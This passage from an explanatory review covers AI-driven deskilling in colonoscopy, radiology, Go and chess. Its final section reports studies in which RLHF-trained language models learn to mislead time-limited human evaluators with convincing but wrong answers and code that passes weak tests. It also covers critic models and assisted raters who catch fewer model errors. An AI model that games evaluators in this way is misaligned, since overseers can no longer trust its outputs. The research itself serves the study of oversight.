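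Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancers in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas are the larger or more abnormal ones, which matter most to patients. They are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

The paper's title refers to deskilling, but its explanation is closer to a lapse of attention. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor in that state has not lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. A true loss of skill also seems unlikely because the exposure to AI was short. The analysis includes an average of only 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor, although screening examinations and the excluded early cases would have added some.

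In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline in detection. Sánchez described the finding as a signal that needs further testing. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

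*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced doctors who had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were beginners who had done between 100 and 1,000.

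The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of using the ADR. Doctors judged the size by eye, using an instrument in the picture as a reference, so the count didn't require waiting for laboratory results. The table compares the results with the Polish ones. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something in the later unaided period than in the earlier one.

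| | Poland: experienced | Norway: experienced | Norway: beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Counted as a find | Any adenoma | Polyp of at least 5 mm | Polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later vs before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

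AI helped the beginners while it was on, and all seven had a higher rate with it than before. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, since the phases always came in the same order. The experienced doctors did not benefit. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software or made little use of its marks.

The beginners' later rate of 36.3% was still above their first-phase rate, mainly because of a change in who did the procedures. Three beginners with below-average rates did only 56 procedures in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first. The other four barely changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%. When differences between doctors are taken into account, the odds ratio is 1.03 and the apparent gain disappears.

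However, that odds ratio does not correct for differences between patients. The beginners' patients in the last phase were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps more common, which could have hidden a small loss of skill among the beginners.

### How large a loss the Norwegian trial could have found

A result of "no significant change" means little if the study had a poor chance of detecting a change. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 procedures per phase in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula requires nearly 1,400. The trial planned for about that many per phase in the two groups combined, but its main analyses treated the groups separately. At the planned size, each group's analysis would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting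 that rise.

The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 procedures in each phase. That gave the trial roughly a 90% chance of detecting a lasting fall of six points, like the one in Poland, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of three points. The beginners did only 476 procedures in their last phase, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large lasting loss among experienced doctors, but weak evidence about smaller losses or about beginners.

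The Polish study also measured unaided work while its doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided searching only as long as a doctor keeps using it. This would explain both results, and it fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial did not test its doctors on AI-free days during the AI phase, so it could not have detected a temporary effect.

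Even if both studies' measurements are correct, the size of the polyps could explain part of the difference. In the randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas. If regular users become careless mainly about small adenomas, the Polish measure would fall while the Norwegian one, which ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, would hardly change. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this.

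The experienced Norwegians may also have paid too little attention to the software's marks to become dependent on them. They used the software more than the Polish doctors in the analysis did, averaging about 180 procedures each, but they could have had the marks on the screen without relying on them.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years. Pedersen and colleagues report that it found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived, and that doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But over three years, gains from ordinary experience could hide a modest harmful effect of AI.

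### Where doctors look

If AI makes unaided searching worse, it might be by changing where doctors look. Good searching involves watching the edges of the screen as well as the middle. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of five Japanese experts during 158 colonoscopies without AI. The experts spent 13.7% of their searching time looking at the bottom edge of the screen in procedures where they found an adenoma, compared with 9.6% in the others. These figures exclude time spent examining and removing polyps, so the difference does not simply reflect doctors looking at polyps they had already found. In an earlier randomised trial by the same group, guiding doctors' eyes to the edges of the screen increased the number of adenomas they found.

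Heinlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, describes how German doctors talk about this skill. He and a colleague observed eight colonoscopies, four with AI, and he draws on interviews with seven gastroenterologists. One spoke of a "circular gaze" that sweeps around the intestinal wall. Another, a resident, complained that "young people just stare into the centre" when they use AI and wait for a box to appear. This is only one doctor's impression of colleagues, but the habit could do harm after the software is turned off. It could also do harm while the software is on, because the software cannot mark tissue the doctor never brings into view.

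Heinlein also describes a specialist who said the software was like having ten extra eyes, then switched it off a few minutes later because the boxes were getting on her nerves. Some doctors felt obliged to take a sample of everything the software marked, including tiny spots they would once have left alone, while others readily overruled it. A doctor who removes every marked spot has a more lenient criterion with AI than without it. If she returns to her old standard when the software is off, her adenoma detection rate (ADR) may fall even though she sees polyps as well as before.

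Eye-tracking studies confirm that AI changes how people search, but their findings differ on how. Both colonoscopy papers cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign of overdependence. Yet the experts in Ishibashi's study made smaller eye movements in the procedures where they found adenomas. Less movement could mean a careful search or a passive one, depending on where the person is looking.

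On breast X-rays, AI marks seem to concentrate radiologists' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jesse Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas containing lesions, examined less of the rest of the breast and were more accurate. In a later mammography study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists' search changed only when the AI's suggestions were wrong. They spent 54 seconds looking at images with false marks, compared with 56 seconds for radiologists without AI.

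*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, found nearly the opposite with chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes visible from the start, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. On images where a box correctly marked a lump, they looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner with the box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been quicker in the second session because they knew the task or remembered some images.

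The averages also don't show how much the three radiologists differed. On 12 images, the simulated AI had missed a lump and drawn no box. One radiologist found eight of these lumps without AI but only two with it, apparently taking the absence of a box to mean that the lungs were clear. The other two did slightly better with AI on these images. The first radiologist was also the fastest, typically spending about five seconds on a correctly marked image, while the others spent 13 to 15.

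### Changes that outlast the marks

Only one of these eye-tracking studies tested people again after the AI was turned off. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six novice and six expert radiologists read 50 chest X-rays before, with and after AI. They divided each image into 49 squares and recorded the order in which each person looked at them. They compared these sequences using the Levenshtein distance, which counts how many squares one must add, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. People who follow a fixed routine produce similar sequences, so their distances are small.

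The novices' searches became much less systematic with AI and stayed less systematic afterwards. The experts' searches did not change significantly. This suggests that an established routine may protect a doctor's unaided search, but the Polish study found a decline among doctors with decades of experience. The two results are only loosely comparable, since a doctor can keep her routine while paying less attention to what she sees.

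The abstract reports no diagnostic accuracy, so the novices' searching may have changed without getting worse. It also doesn't mention a group that read the images three times without AI. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of practice, since novices might abandon a rigid routine as they get used to a task.

### Searching before or after the marks appear

If marks draw people's eyes from the start, doctors could search alone first and see the marks afterwards. Radiologists call software used this way a second reader, and software that shows its marks from the start a concurrent reader. The first search gives doctors regular practice without marks and produces the independent answer needed to detect overreliance.

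Matsumoto's experiment did not test this remedy, because it compared marks from the start with no marks. A more direct test is under way at University Hospitals of Leicester. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking (CREAITED)*, about 20 health professionals will each read 25 chest X-rays in two sessions at least four weeks apart. In one session they will see the AI's output before the X-ray, and in the other they will see the X-ray first. They will answer after seeing the first source and can change their answer after seeing both. Half will start with the AI-first session and half with the X-ray-first session, which avoids the problem in Matsumoto's design. The trial was still enrolling participants in 2026 and has no results yet. It will show how order affects the reading of a single image, but not whether working in either order for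 months affects a person's unaided skill.

Searching first may not be enough if people know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Someone who expects a second check may leave the difficult parts to it.

The remedy is also harder to apply in colonoscopy than in radiology. An X-ray stays on the screen, so a radiologist can finish looking before turning on the AI's marks. In a colonoscopy the camera keeps moving, and Heinlein points out that the doctor has to respond to a box within seconds. To search each stretch without the AI first, she would have to pass over it twice, which would make the procedure longer.

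### Trainees who learned with AI

Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning have no unaided skill to lose, but they may never develop it. In a study of six trainees in Poland, however, Orzeszko and colleagues found that those who learned with AI did develop this skill. Three had trained with AI and three without it, and each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then did alone and without AI.

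The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with eight for the others, although this figure was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to inspect the bowel more closely from the frequent alerts during training.

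The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. In earlier research that the paper cites, detection rates among trainees ranged from 14% to 36%, so one or two naturally thorough doctors in the AI group could have produced a difference of five points. The reported confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points reflects the number of patients and does not account for differences between doctors.

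The result does not contradict the Norwegian trial, whose beginners showed no lasting gain. The odds ratio between the two groups of trainees was 1.27, which is within the range consistent with the Norwegian data. The Norwegian beginners also had less practice with AI, between 69 and 107 colonoscopies each, and had already learned the basics without it.

Some of the doctors Heinlein interviewed said that trainees should work without AI at certain stages to develop a trained eye of their own. Orzeszko's study cannot show whether that would work better than using AI throughout. But the AI's marks might also help trainees learn. Trainees can find out from laboratory results whether the polyps they removed were adenomas, but not which polyps they missed. A box around a polyp they have just overlooked shows them what they missed, provided that a supervisor or the laboratory confirms that it is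 a polyp.

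## Go and chess players who learn from stronger programs

Go and chess players can have a program check every move of a game as soon as it is over, and the program plays far better than any person. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

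### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In 2023, Shin and colleagues published the best-known study of what professionals learned from such programs. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after it and after the move the program would have chosen, and a smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. A move counted as novel if it did not occur in earlier recorded play, and a game counted as more novel the earlier its first novel move appeared.

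Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions barely changed for 66 years, then began to improve after 2016–2017. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game. New moves had been worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

The timing alone does not show that programs caused the improvement, but two other studies, both summarized in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), make this more likely. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed about the same until a free program of the new kind came out in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Players therefore seem to have improved once they could study with a program, not simply because AlphaGo's victory inspired them.

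The other study, also by Shin and colleagues, compared professionals who had access to such a program with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. The soldiers are the closest thing to a control group in the research on Go, but they probably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, which could have held them back even with a program.

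### Copied moves and new ones

A player can improve by memorizing a program's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty cannot rule this out because it compares a move with earlier human games. It would count a move as novel even if the player had found it while studying with a program at home, as long as no one had played it in a tournament before.

Agreement between people's moves and a program's is also hard to interpret. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had been growing long before such programs existed, presumably because people were getting better at Go. It then rose steeply from 2017, when one became available to the public, which suggests that copying added to the trend. Digital Watch's *How AI changed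 the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day with programs such as KataGo and copy their moves. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice a little over 37% of the time. He must find most of his moves some other way, though some of these may be the program's second choice.

A better test is how people play after they leave the positions they prepared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) offers some evidence by measuring how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another. Professionals now sustain more interdependent positions than their predecessors did, and come close to the strongest programs in this respect. Memorization is a less likely explanation for this than for a new opening move, although a memorized opening could lead to such positions. Interdependence is also not a measure of skill. Among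 human players in general, weaker ones have more interdependent positions because they get into many local fights.

### Why the best chess players changed less

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that it had made him "a very different player". Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect in 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. The best players' decisions had improved gradually, with no jump when the new programs arrived. Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was high but no better than in 2012 and 2013.

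Chess may differ from Go because its players had less left to learn from the new programs. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program had a rating of about 2,000 and the best human nearly 4,000, so professionals had little to learn from programs. In chess, ordinary programs had overtaken every human by the mid-2000s, and the new ones were only slightly stronger. Bilalić and colleagues also cite work by Gaessler and Piezunka on the chess computers of the 1980s, which helped only players weaker than the computer.

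The Go and chess studies also measured different things. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game, when players rely most on preparation, so they may have missed improvements in opening play. Their data end in 2021, soon after the new technology became widely available.

### What a concept vector is

Most players learn from a program by checking which move it would play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the ideas behind the moves and teach those instead.

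AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a list of numbers at each layer. A concept vector assigns a weight to each number in a layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that the network represents many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that human players lack, so they could not start from a list of named concepts.

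They used AlphaZero's planning instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for weights that gave the positions in the chosen continuation higher scores than those in a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were 3, 1 and 2 in the chosen continuation and 1, 1 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 3 and 1, so they would qualify. The real layers had thousands of numbers, and the scores had to be higher at every step and against several rejected continuations. (For plans that aim to prevent something, they had to be lower.) From the weights that qualified, the method chose a set in which most were zero, to keep the concept as simple as possible.

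### Teachable and new

This method produces many vectors that are useless or describe something players already know. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student had to agree with AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of the positions involving the concept, a requirement that removed 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. It learned more from them than from random positions from AlphaZero's games.

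The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters. But people may already know a concept that is rare in recorded games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they found often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

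In one example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. AlphaZero later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally count as a loss of three points. The sacrifice works only because of the weakened king.

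### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster got a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a name or explanation for any concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not score the study phase. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

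| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players did better after studying, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With that average, and with three of the 13 concepts unchanged and two worse, an ordinary standard error would be at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

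It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have noticed that the answers tended to be strange, quiet moves and become more willing to choose them. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that such experienced players are less susceptible to it. In signal detection theory, this would be a shift in criterion. It would raise the grandmasters' scores on these puzzles but make them worse in positions where the natural move is best. Including such positions among the puzzles would have revealed the shift.

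A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, then took the same final test, would also have helped show how much of the gain came from the concepts. The researchers made this comparison with their artificial student but not with people. Without it, part of the gain could also be due to differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues fairly call their experiment a proof of concept. It suggests that the best players in the world can learn something from AlphaZero's examples after a short period of study, but it does not show that they remembered it or won more games with it.

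### Who asks for feedback

Most chess players learn without researchers choosing their lessons. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 people on Lichess, a free website where anyone can have the program Stockfish analyse a finished game. The site does not show which player requested an analysis, so the researchers used games against bots, where the human almost certainly made the request. The data spanned more than five years and included up to 50 games per person.

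Players asked for feedback on 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses. Players' accuracy rose slightly with each analysed loss and fell by about as much with each analysed win. Accuracy averaged 88 out of 100, and it would take 20 analysed losses to raise it by one point.

Riedl and Bogert argue that feedback did not cause even this gain, because motivated players study their losses more and would have improved anyway. After they corrected statistically for motivation, the effect of feedback was zero. But the correction may have removed a real benefit. It includes a term for losing that lowers accuracy by 5.17 points, almost exactly the usual difference between won and lost games, so it seems to adjust for the result of the same game in which accuracy was measured. If feedback helps people play better and so lose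 less often, this adjustment would hide some of the improvement.

They also report that AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Accuracy rose by 0.037 points per analysed game among the more skilled half of players and by 0.021 among the less skilled half. These figures are not corrected for motivation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

### A narrower choice of openings

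If everyone learns from the same program, they may all start to play alike. On the chess site Lichess, players who had used the analysis feature on more games played a smaller variety of openings as a group. To test whether the feature's feedback caused this, Riedl and Bogert compared the days before and after 42 updates to the site. The variety of openings across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after updates that concerned the analysis feature, and rose by 0.19 after other updates.

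Riedl and Bogert call this effect causal, but their study design has weaknesses. They counted an update as AI-related if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which does not show that more people used the feature afterwards. The updates also came about every three weeks, so the period after one often overlapped with the period before the next.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) examines four centuries of Go games and reports that the new programs disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. Variety peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Programs may have sped up a convergence that better communication had started. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), however, 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style.

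### Why board games suit this kind of learning

Go and chess players have better conditions for learning than most of the people in the earlier cases. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can evaluate every decision in it within seconds. Players therefore get nearly ground-truth feedback, like the people whose estimates improved with the accurate algorithm in the moving-dots task. Professionals also have strong reasons to study their mistakes. Tournaments ban outside help, so every tournament game tests what a player can do without the program. The Polish doctors faced that test only on days when the software was off.

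Even so, people cannot always learn from a correct answer. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that a program's evaluation often depends on a long series of precise moves that most players could not find. A beginner who copies the first move may end up in a position she cannot handle. The grandmasters in Schut's experiment could work out the purpose of a continuation for themselves, but one still called the puzzles "very complicated".

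Go players have had programs available since 2017, so their games cannot show whether the new knowledge would survive without the programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) examines this question in the laboratory, with 30 small populations, each spanning five generations of participants. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation and none later, so any strategy the machines discovered could last only if people passed it on. The paper argues that a population can preserve even strategies that are hard to teach when people have several others to learn from.

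## Finding errors in polished answers

Unlike a Go program, which learns by winning games, a chatbot learns partly from people's approval of its answers. It has therefore adapted to what human judges find convincing, and some of its mistakes may have survived training because the judges did not notice them.

### Training on approval

Developers usually train language models on people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the language model writes many more answers, and training adjusts it so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely.

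*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what rating the reward model predicts. RLHF directly raises only the predicted rating. When people can easily spot mistakes, correct answers get higher ratings and the model becomes more accurate, but when they can't, a confident tone or an invented statistic may raise the rating as much as a correct answer would.

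*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from the evaluator. But in one of the tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language than it had before RLHF.

### Answers that became harder to judge

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to measure the effect on human evaluators. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

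The researchers compared how each model answered 250 questions before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model made for that task and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
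| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The increase came from changes in the answers rather than in the evaluators, who did not know whether an answer came from before or after training and tried about as hard in both cases. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on those from the original.

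The programming task suggests how this happened. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

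Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

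The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or the training for the programming task, where the software had cut about a third of the problems short. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, says they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. It also includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that cutting long texts is common in training. The team says it hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

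The human evaluators had the whole passage, so the results show that a model trained to persuade a judge who cannot check its answers can also persuade one who can check them a little. But the reading experiment does not show that RLHF usually makes models misleading, since correct answers may be the easiest way to win approval when the judge has enough information.

### When the output looks finished

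Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines how often people question a chatbot's answers in everyday use. The company sampled 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, appeared in each conversation. The framework behind the index lists 24 behaviours, but Anthropic could not observe the other 13 because they happen outside the chat.

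In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or code. The table shows how users behaved differently in these conversations than in the rest.

| What the user did | Difference when there was an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
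| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Perhaps they assumed that work was finished because it looked finished, as Anthropic suggests. But the index shows only a correlation, because users chose what to ask for. Someone designing a web page may care less about facts than someone asking for a legal analysis. Someone who receives a program can also test it by running it, which is often a better check than asking Claude about it. That test wouldn't appear in the conversation. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same content, with the same errors, either as plain chat or as a finished document.

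The index also found that users who refined their requests over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic advises people to keep the conversation going, but longer conversations give people more chances to question its reasoning. The data cover a single week, so they can't show whether people become more or less critical with experience. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones.

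### Agreeing with the conclusion

People may check an argument less closely when they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 800 online workers. Each participant saw a description and picture of one moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and an explanation of the verdict. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

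The table gives the share of people who reported an error. The d′ values are calculated from these percentages, with the 15.5% for sound explanations as the false-alarm rate.

| Explanation | Reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Missing steps are harder to notice because readers have nothing on the page to object to. They also seem to be the most common fault in practice. Park and colleagues found them in more than half of the unaltered explanations they examined from six models.

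People who overlooked an error agreed with the verdict more than people who reported one (4.08 versus 3.30 on a seven-point scale). Noticing an error may have lowered people's agreement, since they answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that agreement reduces attention.

The paper concludes that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, because people reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 47.0% of neutral ones. But these averages seem to include explanations with sound reasoning. A confident tone may have made people less likely to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

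In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (November 2026) separated agreement with an adviser's conclusion from agreement with its reasons. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a parent who cares more about family than career has to choose between a promotion and time with the children. One adviser recommended family time because being present matters. The second also recommended family time, but because it would leave the parent free for a better job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help the family.

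In 40% of choices, participants said they would consult the adviser who shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion. They chose the adviser who shared both their reasons and their conclusion 31% of the time, and the one who shared only their conclusion 29% of the time. When an adviser shared their conclusion, also sharing their reasons made no detectable difference to how often participants chose that adviser.

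The experiment did not test whether people pay little attention to the reasons for a conclusion they like, though that would fit the result. The advice contained no planted errors, and the researchers inferred each person's preferred conclusion from the questionnaire without asking what the person would do. The popularity of the dissenting adviser suggests that people who ask for advice often want more than agreement. Participants were warier of advisers that would act on their behalf, turning down all three in 38% of cases, compared with 12% when the adviser would only give advice.

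### A second model as critic

If people overlook errors, another model could point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT wrote, and used the results to train a critic called CriticGPT. They compared its reviews with those of experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

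CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more false problems. Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so a critic's catch rate can be high partly because it flags more problems overall.

Some contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews. The edited reviews covered the serious faults about as fully as CriticGPT's originals, and more fully than reviews by contractors working alone. They contained fewer false problems than the originals but more than the unaided contractors' reviews. The contractors who edited often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

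McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated a "flawless" answer as having a serious problem only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. Some reviewers may also have accepted critiques that were wrong, since there was no independent record of which ones were right.

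Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check. A very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) hints at a milder problem. Four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have been fair, but reviewers who all start from one critique are likely to share its mistakes, and a vote among them lacks the advantage that Russell's five experts gained from using different clues.

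### Fewer corrections with help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested other kinds of help in the largest recent experiment with human evaluators. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third condition, raters used Google's Gemini, which divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

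Sonnet alone would get about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Raters working alone answered about 127 of those correctly, but raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got only about 71 right. The assisted raters made up for most of this loss by doing better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the 62.5% for raters working alone. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the share of questions Gemini got wrong that people answered correctly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its reviewers were catching fewer of the model's mistakes.

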